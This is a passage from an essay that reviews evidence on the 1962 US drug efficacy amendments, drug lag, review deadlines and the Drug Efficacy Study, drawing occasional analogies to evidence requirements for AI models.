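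### Peltzman's estimate of the loss

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known estimate in 1973. He worked out how the supply of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, measuring demand by such things as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, assuming the same relationship had continued. The actual number was far lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. Econlib reports his averages as 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after.

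To put a value on the loss, Peltzman also had to judge how many useless drugs the law had kept out. According to the political scientist David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have started high and dropped as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could save only about $100 million a year. He estimated that the law also caused yearly losses of $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, since it restricted what companies could claim, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year was about the size of a "5-10 percent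 excise tax on all prescriptions sold", as Peltzman put it in a passage quoted by the Becker Friedman Institute.

The forecast depends only on demand. If companies had run short of promising compounds, or had become more cautious for reasons unrelated to the law, the resulting loss would still have appeared as its effect.

The valuation has a different weakness, which is that it relies on doctors noticing when a drug does not work. Seidman points out that a doctor who runs no large controlled experiments learns little from experience. Daniel Carpenter makes the same point about patients in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation (Ep. 121)* (2021). He calls drugs credence goods, meaning that even people who recover cannot really know whether the drug was the reason. If that is right, demand for a worthless drug could hold steady for four years, and Peltzman's method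 would treat the steady demand as evidence that the drug was useful. (He did have a separate check, since expert ratings put fewer than a tenth of new entities in the ineffective group both before and after 1962.)

When Peltzman testified to Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee in 1973, he argued that a real advance should at least sell better than the average drug. Nelson objected by naming a drug that doctors prescribed often but that most experts thought they should hardly use at all. Both could be right, because good drugs may sell well even if some drugs that sell well aren't good. The same objection applies to treating an AI model's popularity as proof of its benefit.

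Carpenter also objects to using the 1973 article as evidence that FDA officials are slow. He says it counted new chemical entities and mostly concerned research regulation, much of which came from Congress. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, add that cost-benefit studies leave out one benefit, the confidence that approval gives buyers. In their model, approval also makes buyers more willing to switch to better products, even if average quality has barely improved. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a direct reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator to judge trials, companies that run cheap, weak ones would drive out those that run good ones. Neither argument estimates the benefit in dollars, so they show that Peltzman's total is incomplete but not that the net loss he found was really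 a net gain.

### Other reasons for the fall

The FDA's main reply was that companies had already made the easy discoveries. Its commissioner in the mid-1970s, Alexander Schmidt, pointed out that new drugs had also become scarcer in England, France and Germany. But American companies supplied many of the drugs sold in those countries, which weakens this evidence. Britain received 57 American-discovered drugs in 1960–62 and only 24 in 1966–68, and the American law may have caused that decline.

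The thalidomide disaster itself may have changed behaviour. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that patients and doctors trusted new drugs less afterwards, and that companies had more reason to fear for their reputations. He thought venturesome research would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

Testing was also becoming more elaborate as toxicology, the study of poisonous effects, improved. A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that companies would have adopted many of the new tests even if the law had not required them, to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. According to Asterisk's review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, parts of the industry had started to use randomised trials for efficacy before 1962. Seidman illustrates the burden of the amendments with the lengths of several applications by one company, Parke-Davis: 27 pages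 in 1938, 430 in 1958, 12,370 in 1962 and about 72,000 in 1968. These were for different drugs, and the 1962 application was for a contraceptive that healthy women would take for years. Even so, the page count grew about 29-fold from 1958 to 1962 and only about sixfold from 1962 to 1968, so much of the growth came before the new rules could have had much effect.

The remaining explanation is that most of the missing drugs were not worth having. Schmidt said in 1974 that important drugs had arrived at a fairly stable rate for 22 years. However, the four lists of important drugs that the FDA drew up between 1971 and 1974 differ widely. On the 1974 list, 22 important drugs arrived in 1957–61, 24 in 1962–66 and 21 in 1967–71. If that list is right, the number of important drugs did not fall between the first two periods, even though the country got 140 fewer new drugs overall. On the 1971 list,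 the number of important drugs fell from 76 to 56 between the same periods.

Grabowski and colleagues used sales to avoid relying on such lists. If the law had kept mainly weak drugs off the market, the new drugs that remained should have sold better on average. But the average new entity accounted for about 0.09 percent of drug sales in 1957–61, 0.09 percent in 1962–66 and 0.07 percent in 1967–71. This makes it hard to believe that only unimportant drugs disappeared. Sales are a poor guide to medical value, though, because a cure for a rare disease sells little and a heavily promoted copy of an existing drug may sell a lot.

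### Baily's attempt to separate the causes

In 1972 the economist Martin Baily tried to measure the effects of the law and of exhausted research opportunities together. He took the number of new chemical entities that American companies discovered and introduced per dollar spent on research about five years earlier. He related this number to whether the year fell after 1961 and to a seven-year average of past introductions, on the theory that many past discoveries leave fewer to make.

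In data for 1954 to 1969, both the law and past discoveries mattered. Baily's equation used natural logarithms, so the law's coefficient of -1.337 means that the law multiplied the cost of a new entity by e^1.337, or about 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added the years up to 1974, the coefficient for past discoveries shrank from -0.039 to -0.003, too small to distinguish from zero, and the law's coefficient grew to -2.26. Taken literally, that would mean the law had raised costs almost tenfold. The law had not changed, but Baily's measure of past discoveries no longer accounted for any of the decline, so the equation attributed nearly all of it to the law.

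### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had gone through the same scientific and social changes under a different law. Britain had a strong research industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide. In 1963 it began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, as the United States had done since 1938, but it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Exhausted research opportunities, fear of another thalidomide and better toxicology should all have reduced British innovation too, so any extra American decline would be the effect of the American law.

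They calculated how many new entities each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for every million dollars of research, in constant 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States (0.232 ÷ 0.039) and about threefold in Britain (0.408 ÷ 0.144). The American fall was about 2.1 times as large as the British one, a difference that the causes shared by both countries do not explain.

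Their regression refines this comparison. British output per dollar declined by about 15 percent a year from 1960 to 1970, and they assumed that American output would have declined at the same rate without the law. With American data for 1954 to 1974, they obtained

log(N/E) = -0.49 - 0.85D - 0.10T₁ - 0.15T₂

Here N is the number of new entities in a year and E is the research spending behind them. D represents the law and is 0 through 1961 and 1 from 1962. T₁ counts the years up to 1960, and T₂ counts the years after 1960.

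When D goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, log(N/E) falls by 0.85, which reduces output per dollar to e^-0.85, or 43%, of what it would otherwise have been. The cost of a new entity is the inverse of output per dollar, so it is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. By this estimate, the drug that cost $11.5 million in 1972 would have cost about $5 million without the amendments.

Grabowski and colleagues also replaced D with the average time the FDA took to approve a new entity, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. The coefficient was -0.46, which implies that the cost of a new drug rose by a factor of (27 ÷ 7)^0.46, or 1.86. When they allowed the gap between research spending and launch to lengthen from 2.5 to 8 years, the estimated factor was 2.16 using D and 1.83 using approval times. They reported a range of 1.8 to 2.3 and concluded that the law had probably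 at least doubled the cost of a new drug.

### How far to trust the estimate

They called the estimate conservative because it attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963. Their best estimate was that this change raised the cost of a British drug by about 40 percent, but the data were too noisy to rule out no effect. British companies also developed drugs with American customers in mind, so the American law probably made their research less productive too. Both effects make the British decline steeper than exhausted opportunities and caution alone would have made it, and so make the American law's effect look smaller than it was. The American data by themselves suggested an underlying decline of about 9 percent a year after 1960, and using that figure would have attributed more of the American decline to the law.

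But the British rate of decline is uncertain because it is estimated from only eleven years of data, and only 1960 and 1961 come before the American change. The regression's margin of error runs from roughly 9 to 21 percent a year. At 9 percent, British output per dollar would have halved between 1960–61 and 1966–70, leaving a factor of about 3 to attribute to the American law. At 21 percent, it would have fallen almost fivefold, leaving a factor of only 1.2. Grabowski and colleagues acknowledged that the British trend had a large variance, but the range they presented as cautious reflects different ways of specifying the equation more than this uncertainty.

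The companies' international business also creates an error in the opposite direction from the ones Grabowski and colleagues stressed, because their American figures include a drug only once it goes on sale in the United States. In 1960–62, 6 of the 57 American-discovered entities introduced in Britain reached the United States later or had not reached it by the mid-1970s. In 1969–71, it was 8 of 21. These drugs had already been invented and were in use in Britain, but the American count included them late or not at all. The estimate therefore describes the cost of getting a new drug onto the American market better than the cost of inventing one.

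The dates raise a further doubt. The amendments became law in October 1962 and the detailed trial regulations followed in 1963, but D counts all of 1962 as part of the new regime. The entire American shortfall relative to Britain had appeared by 1962–66. A rule that only added two years of testing would also cause a sudden gap in launches, but launches should then have recovered, and in the United States they did not.

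British experience after 1971 fits the theory that regulation was responsible, but does not prove it. Output per dollar fell by more than half in Britain between 1966–70 and 1970–74, as the country began to require proof of efficacy, but by only a quarter in the United States. Over the whole period from 1960–61 to 1970–74, it fell almost sevenfold in Britain and eightfold in the United States. One would expect this pattern if similar rules had similar effects in the two countries at different times, but also if both industries were running out of discoveries and the American one ran out sooner. Grabowski and colleagues relied on the years before 1971 because regulation and the other causes were harder to tell apart afterwards.

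The studies therefore give good reason to think the amendments made new drugs substantially more expensive. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but a much smaller effect or a tripling is also possible.

### What a new drug costs now

In an Econlib essay, critics of the efficacy rule put the cost of developing a drug at $2.56 billion for the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. Their figure for today, at least $8 billion, is a projection that assumes costs kept growing at their recent pace.

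The critics cite cost growth of 7.5 percent a year. At that rate, costs rise by a factor of 2.3, the increase that Grabowski and colleagues attribute to the amendments, in less than 12 years. Congress did not raise the standard of proof at that pace, and relaxed it in 1997 by allowing approval on one trial with supporting evidence. The FDA may have required more evidence under the same legal wording, but the 1962 change cannot by itself explain an increase that continued for fifty years.

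Pivotal trials are also a small part of the total cost. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one at $30 million to $150 million. If half of such trials fail, a one-trial rule costs $60 million to $300 million per approved drug, or 2 to 12 percent of the $2.56 billion total. This estimate leaves out the smaller trials before the pivotal one and the return investors need while they wait for the results. Still, it suggests that an AI developer required to run one controlled study would face far less than the full cost of developing a drug.

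### Several new powers at once

Besides requiring proof of efficacy, the 1962 amendments gave the FDA authority over human trials, so a company had to submit its animal results and testing plan before giving a new compound to anyone. They also added controls on advertising claims and ended approval by default. The variable D covers all of these changes together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The comparison with Britain doesn't separate them either, because British companies submitted trial plans voluntarily until 1971, when both the plans and proof of efficacy became compulsory.

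This distinction matters for AI because a legislature could require evidence of benefit but let developers run trials however they liked, or it could also make them get permission before each trial. The factor of 2.3 is an estimate for the whole American package, and nobody can tell from these studies how much of it a benefit requirement would cause on its own.

Comparing kinds of drugs could help isolate the effect of the efficacy test. Grabowski and colleagues noted that it is presumably easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does, and that the pharmacologist William Wardell had found the United States much further behind Britain in heart drugs. That gap is consistent with the efficacy test slowing innovation, but it may also reflect how the FDA was run. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its own staff blamed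 a single official who could block them and who thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency's managers began to clear the bottleneck in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the FDA had improved markedly, although the efficacy requirement was still in force.

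## What delay in approval costs patients

Even a drug that survives development can reach the market too late for some patients it would have helped. In the United States, a company spends years testing the drug on people, and then the FDA spends months or years reviewing the results. An efficacy requirement mainly affects the trials, because it determines what the company has to show. The length of the review depends largely on how many reviewers the agency has and how they work, and Congress can shorten the review without changing the standard of proof.

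### Years of trials and months of review

William Wardell, a persistent critic of the FDA in the 1970s, reported in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* that by 1976 the average new drug took nearly nine years to get from the company's request to begin human trials to approval. Trials took about six of those years and review took two and a half.

The efficacy rule can't account for all six years of trials. Companies also use trials to find side effects and choose doses, and most would want to know whether a drug works before paying to launch it. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues found in *Pharmaceutical Innovation* (1978) that companies had stopped testing half of their candidates within about 15 months of starting human trials. Companies had applied for approval of only one in eight of the drugs that entered American trials before 1970. The FDA approved 88 percent of those applications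 within five years. Companies therefore did most of the rejecting themselves, though some were presumably guessing what the FDA would accept.

The average drug review took 7 months before the 1962 amendments and 27 months from 1967. By 1979 it took 34 months, according to congressional auditors, although the legal limit was six. Proof of efficacy gave officials more to read, but reviews can be slow without it. Makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines already on the market, do not have to repeat the efficacy trials, yet their median wait for approval in 2015 was 42 months, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

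### Drugs that reached Britain first

A drug lag is the delay between a drug's arrival in one country and its arrival in another with stricter or slower approval. The name comes from Wardell's comparison of the United States with Britain, which began with *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). The updated figures in Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* cover 180 drugs that appeared between 1962 and 1971. By the end of that period, 82 had reached both countries, 77 had reached only Britain, and 21 had reached only the United States. Of the 82, Britain got 43 first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years.

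Some of the late drugs were important. Rifampin was one of the least toxic of the highly effective treatments for tuberculosis, which killed more than 6,000 Americans in 1968. The United States was the fifty-first country to get it. Doctors abroad were already using the heart drug propranolol for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, before the FDA approved it for that use in 1973.

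Wardell and Lasagna also tried to count the deaths from one delay. Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, which is much less dangerous in overdose than a barbiturate, five years before the United States did. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in those years. A third of those deaths, about 1,200, could have been prevented if American doctors had switched to the safer pills as readily as doctors in New Zealand, where the national poisons centre had recommended them.

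Few American doctors knew about the drugs that were available abroad but not yet approved in the United States. At a teaching hospital in Rochester, New York, only 6 of 45 relevant specialists had heard of salbutamol, which British experts by then preferred to every other drug for opening the airways in asthma.

Other delays did patients little or no harm. Each country had cancer drugs that the other lacked, but Wardell and Lasagna found none that was outstandingly good or bad. Britain got clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, four years earlier, which they called a distinct advantage provided that it prevented vascular disease. An American trial had already failed to show a benefit in people who had survived a heart attack, and a later World Health Organization trial found more deaths among men who took clofibrate than among those who didn't. The drug did lower cholesterol, but it took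 a trial that counted heart attacks and deaths to show that this was not enough.

The FDA argued that the lag had also protected Americans, citing practolol, a heart drug that injured many British patients. Wardell replied that practolol, given to the right patients after a heart attack, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) accepted that Britain had suffered more harm from new drugs but judged that it had gained on balance. He relied heavily on expert opinion, since hardly anyone had measured how much good drugs did in ordinary use. Britain also monitored drugs more closely after they went on sale, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had merely approved drugs sooner.

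The lag persisted after 1971, when Britain joined the United States in requiring proof of efficacy. If that requirement had caused the lag, the lag should have faded once both countries had it. Lasagna and colleagues found that the largest gaps had narrowed by 1976, but that of the new drugs reaching both countries, 2.4 times as many still reached Britain first as reached the United States first. *The drug lag*, a later update, put the American delay at 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87.

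How each country made its decisions may explain part of the difference. Grabowski writes in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* that part-time outside experts made the British decisions and full-time officials made the American ones, and that only the officials' careers depended on their decisions. Wardell himself called the efficacy requirement reasonable and blamed the FDA's interpretation of it.

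### How many lives a year's delay costs

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated how many deaths would result if every new drug arrived a year later. The calculation starts with the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 from diseases that drugs had helped to control, chiefly high blood pressure and stroke. After consulting medical experts, Gieringer judged that new drugs had reduced annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people over those 27 years, or by an average of a further 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. A one-year delay would have raised each year's death rate by that yearly average. In a country of about 200 million people, this means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade.

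This estimate assumes that a year's delay in approval postpones all the later benefits by a year. Gieringer conceded that it may not, since doctors made little use of blood-pressure drugs until a public education campaign in the 1970s, many years after the first ones appeared. Most of the drugs behind the fall in deaths also reached the market before 1962, when reviews were still short. The result is therefore an estimate of the deaths a hypothetical year's delay would cause, whether the delay came from trials or review, and not a count of people who died because of the efficacy rule.

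Slow review led to deaths in Gieringer's example of timolol, a drug related to propranolol. A trial published in 1981 showed that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year by preventing deaths from second heart attacks. The FDA approved it for that use seven months later, and Gieringer calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people who could have lived died in the meantime.

Gieringer then counted deaths from 1974, when earlier evidence had supported the same conclusion, and estimated a total of 45,000 to 70,000. But for most of those seven years, the results of the decisive trial were not yet available. Propranolol was on sale throughout, and doctors could legally have prescribed it after heart attacks, but they were reluctant to use drugs for unapproved purposes. Approving timolol in 1974 would have removed that obstacle without giving doctors the evidence that persuaded them in 1981,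 so this larger estimate probably overstates how many deaths earlier approval alone could have prevented.

Once one trial has given a clear answer, requiring another can cause deaths among the patients who go untreated. Wardell describes a study of about 50 patients with a severe brain infection, in which the drug arabinoside-A cut the death rate from 70 percent to less than 30 percent. The FDA accepted the single study. If it had required a second trial against a placebo, about 40 more of every 100 untreated patients would have died than if they had received the drug. Those deaths would have resulted from the standard of proof itself, not from slow review.

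### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay the FDA when they apply for approval, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits itself to deadlines. For most applications these came to be six to ten months, depending on the drug's priority. Congressional auditors reported that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The law did not lower the standard of proof. (Fees don't guarantee speed, though. Mulligan notes that generic drugs began to carry similar fees in 2012, and that their median wait then rose from 32 months to 42.)

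The lag also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the 190 drugs that both agencies approved, the FDA approved 121 first. For 2011 to 2015 the medians were 306 and 383 days. The order of approval reflects more than regulators' speed, because companies choose where to apply first and high American prices give them a reason to start there. But the United States overtook Europe while still requiring proof of efficacy, so a country can keep the requirement without a long review.

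Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most about 56,000 through drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain by estimating the economic value of earlier access and converting it into life-years, not by counting patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun give that value, which includes drug companies' profits, as $18 billion to $31 billion, implying a rate of $100,000 per life-year. They value the lost life-years at up to $16.6 billion, or about $300,000 each. At that higher rate, the gain would equal only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and its lower end would barely exceed the maximum loss.

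Philipson and colleagues call their figure for the loss an extreme upper bound because they blame the law for every withdrawn drug and assume that none of those drugs helped anyone. But they took the number of injuries from voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of the lower number died and lost ten years of life each, patients lost 220,000 life-years to that one drug. It's unclear how much of this loss to blame on fast review, since officials who took longer over the same trial results might have approved Vioxx anyway.

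Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker looked for harm from the deadlines. Harvard Magazine reports that they compared approval times with later withdrawals and safety warnings, and found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216. At the lower rate, about 3 of the 97 would have had such problems, not 14.

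Drugs approved in the months after a deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). The longer reviews that difficult drugs need would not alone produce that pattern. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA responded with its own figures, in which the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant, and that the researchers rechecked their data and stood by their findings. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could point to a particular drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

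Both studies concern how quickly officials should review the evidence. They don't measure how much the efficacy requirement harms or helps patients, because companies had to prove efficacy both before and after 1992. Carpenter's results are a warning about rigid deadlines more than about fast review in general.

### Covid vaccines and untested substitutes

Trials accounted for nearly all the wait for the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020 and gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, less than three weeks after the company applied.

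In a working paper, the economist Casey Mulligan estimates that such a delay costs the United States about a trillion dollars, assuming it lasts half a year. *Peltzman Revisited*, the published version, appeared a year later (Mulligan 2022). Readers can scale the estimate for a longer or shorter delay, but Mulligan does not work out how much sooner the FDA could safely have acted.

The simpler of two methods counts only deaths. It takes 500,000 Covid deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death, which is low because most victims were old or ill. Half a year's delay then costs

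0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion.

The other method adds the cost of what people do to avoid infection while they wait for a vaccine. In *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic*, Mulligan (2021) estimates that a full shutdown of nonessential activity reduces private production by about 25 percent and costs almost $18,000 per household per quarter, or about $4.3 trillion nationally over six months. If a vaccine would raise production by 5 percent, a fifth of that reduction, the delay costs about $0.85 trillion. Deaths add $0.17 trillion to $0.35 trillion, for a total of just over $1 trillion. With production gains of 3 to 10 percent, the total ranges from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion, so the estimate depends mainly on how much a vaccine would have raised production.

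This estimate bears on the efficacy requirement, but it leaves out the purpose of the trials, which was to find out whether the vaccines worked. The 90 percent figure depends on trial evidence that nobody had in the summer of 2020. If a vaccine had only an even chance of working, the expected gain from releasing it six months early would be about half as large, and smaller still if people who wrongly thought they were protected took more risks. A gain of half a trillion dollars would still justify a great deal of risk in a pandemic. The gain from releasing a drug early would be far smaller if it treated a mild condition and good alternatives were already on sale.

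Mulligan argues more generally that people waiting for approval turn to substitutes that no regulator has tested. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) adds this point to the older complaint about an "invisible graveyard" of patients who die before a good drug arrives. The substitutes Mulligan describes are mostly ordinary precautions taken during Covid. Schools closed and pupils learned less, with little detectable effect on infections. A fifth of adults skipped or delayed appointments for serious health problems. Shops could sell thermometers to people who feared they had Covid, but not more accurate tests that the FDA had not yet approved.

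The FDA did not order the school closures, and schools in most states first closed on the day Moderna's first trial volunteer received a dose, so no approval rule could have prevented the early closures. Later closures are a better example of harm from delayed approval, because many districts waited for teachers to be vaccinated before reopening. To judge the harm from a delay, a regulator has to compare the new product with what people will use in the meantime. For a delayed AI tutor, that might be an older model that nobody has tested either.

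## What happens to drugs whose efficacy nobody has to prove

The case for an efficacy test rests on the useless and harmful drugs it keeps from patients. Nobody can count those directly in a country that has the test, because the worst candidates never go on sale. But many medicines have been sold without having to pass the test, or had to pass it only later, starting with those already on the American market in 1962. They give some idea of what reaches patients without it.

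### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 amendments covered old drugs as well as new ones. Companies had been selling thousands of products on evidence of safety alone, and after a two-year grace period the FDA had to judge whether each one worked. It lacked the staff, so in 1966 it asked for help from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on scientific questions. As the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) recounts, 180 specialists sat on thirty panels, each covering a type of drug. They read the company's case for its product, asked it for more evidence, searched the FDA's files and added what they knew from the medical literature. They judged every claim on the label separately, so a drug sold for five conditions received five ratings, ranging from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

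The panels ran no trials of their own, so a claim could fail either because the drug did not work or because nobody had tested it properly. When a drug failed review, the FDA gave its maker a limited time to produce controlled trials before ordering the drug off the market.

The FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* reports that, as of 1984, the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective (65 percent) and 1,051 not effective (31 percent), with 167 cases pending. A product could stay on sale if just one of its uses was shown to be effective, so even the products counted as effective had often been sold for other uses that were not.

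In *Cardiovascular Drugs* (1970), Edward Freis, who chaired one of the two panels on heart drugs, described the evidence for digitalis and many blood-pressure drugs as good or excellent. Several other categories, he wrote, had no well-designed controlled trials, only a few testimonials. Long-acting nitrites, which doctors prescribed to prevent angina, show how those testimonials could arise. In one careful study, none of the long-acting pills did better than a placebo, but half of the patients on the placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months. A doctor who prescribed the long-acting pills would therefore have seen many patients improve.

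The best-known case was Panalba, an antibiotic that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. It combined tetracycline, which works against many infections, with a second antibiotic, novobiocin. About 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) reports that an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies, done in 1960 or earlier, that the company had never submitted. In one, a double-blind trial of 50 patients with pneumonia, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, expected about one in five patients who took novobiocin to have an allergic reaction. Most of these were rashes, but a few patients suffered liver damage or blood disorders, and Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among users.

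Those side effects might have been tolerable if novobiocin had cured people whom tetracycline could not. Officials could call them unacceptable only once they knew that novobiocin added no benefit, so in this case the judgment about safety depended on evidence about efficacy.

Upjohn and another maker of combined antibiotics collected almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, some of which repeated the companies' suggested wording. The FDA received ten letters supporting its position. A judge in Upjohn's home city let the company keep selling Panalba while it contested the FDA's decision. The drug left the market only in 1970, after an appeals court ruled for the FDA.

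Other disputes lasted far longer. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on isoxsuprine in July 2020. Half a century earlier, Freis's panel had found hardly any evidence for the group of blood-vessel drugs that includes isoxsuprine. The case on slow-release nitroglycerin pills is one of several still open, and the agency lets such drugs stay on sale until it decides.

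The FDA began a similar review of non-prescription drugs in 1972. About a decade later, *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the agency had finished 4 of 64 categories. Phenylephrine, a decongestant, passed an early stage of the review in 1976. Americans spent about $1.8 billion on products containing it in 2022. In 2023 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that the usual oral dose does not work, and the agency proposed removing oral phenylephrine the following year.

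India has had the same trouble with antibiotic combinations. According to *Regulatory enforcement of the marketing of fixed-dose combinations in India*, the authorities acted in 2007 against combinations that manufacturers were selling without central approval. Legal challenges followed, and the first bans on antibiotics among them came in 2019. Once a product is on the market, its maker has revenue to defend and a reason to prolong the dispute. Requiring evidence before release is practical, whatever one thinks of the standard, because a company waiting for approval wants a quick answer.

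### Why Peltzman counted fewer bad drugs

The experts whose ratings Peltzman used judged fewer than a tenth of new drugs ineffective, while the Drug Efficacy Study rejected almost a third of products. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

Peltzman counted new compounds, while the panels counted products, including rival brands and mixtures of old ingredients. Freis's panels reviewed more than 50 preparations of a single plant, *Rauwolfia serpentina*, so one judgement about a crude plant extract could add dozens of products to the total. Mixtures did especially badly. Among 68 psychiatric products in the study, the FDA eventually withdrew 16 of the 19 combinations but only 17 of the 49 products with a single ingredient.

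The standards also differed. Peltzman used American Medical Association ratings, which recorded what experts thought of a drug, while the panels asked whether controlled studies supported each claim. In March 1962 President Kennedy cited tests of new compounds that the association had listed since 1956. According to Mintz, the tests failed to support at least one of the maker's claims for more than 20 percent of these compounds. Peltzman also counted single compounds, but the failure rate here was at least twice as high as his because one unsupported claim was enough to fail.

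"Ineffective" could also mean something quite mild. A combination drug failed if it worked no better than its ingredients taken separately. Panalba failed on those grounds, but in most cases a pneumonia patient who took it still got a working dose of tetracycline. That patient was much better off than someone who bought a worthless diabetes remedy.

Peltzman's count suits a study of innovation, but it leaves out much of what patients took, since fixed combinations made up 83 of the 200 most popular prescription products in the late 1960s. The panels' count errs in the other direction, because it includes drugs that may have worked. Emylcamate, a tranquilliser, was withdrawn after the panels' study. In an earlier trial, 72 percent of anxious patients had done well on it, compared with 64 percent on an established drug, but the researchers had abandoned their placebo group partway through,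 so the trial couldn't show whether either drug worked. No company was eager to pay for a better trial.

Peltzman found that drugs rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, which gives no sign that the law had removed them from the market. Few new compounds fell into this group in either period, though, so one or two popular drugs could have changed the result. Mulligan notes that the drugs rated ineffective lost market share after launch, which suggests that doctors learned to avoid them.

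### The CAST trial and surrogate endpoints

Researchers use surrogate endpoints because measuring them takes less time and fewer patients than measuring the outcomes people care about. Cholesterol can fall within weeks, while a difference in heart attacks may take years to appear. But a drug may improve the surrogate without improving the outcome, or may make the outcome worse through another effect.

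The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example. People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. In the late 1970s Wardell complained that such drugs were reaching Americans too slowly, with only two approved between 1962 and 1975. The FDA approved flecainide and encainide in the mid-1980s on evidence that they suppressed irregular beats. Doctors then gave them to many heart-attack survivors who had mild symptoms or none.

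The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, paid for a trial to find out whether these patients lived longer. Researchers first gave each patient a drug, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial, in which half kept taking the drug and half switched to a placebo without knowing it. Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 8.3 percent of patients on flecainide or encainide had died (63 of 755), compared with 3.5 percent on the placebo (26 of 743), which means the drugs had killed about one patient in every 21.

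The treatment had succeeded in every one of these patients by the surrogate measure, so their heart tracings would have reassured a doctor. Reports of side effects would not have exposed the problem either, because heart-attack survivors often die suddenly anyway and each death looked like a result of the disease. The excess deaths showed up only against a comparison group. Freis had made a related point in 1970, warning that an angina drug's effect on an exercise heart tracing gave no assurance of long-term benefit.

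CAST supports efficacy testing that measures the right outcome. American law already required proof of efficacy when these drugs were approved, and the drugs met that requirement, but it relied on the wrong measure. A requirement based on benchmark scores for AI models could fail in the same way.

### Promising results that later trials reversed

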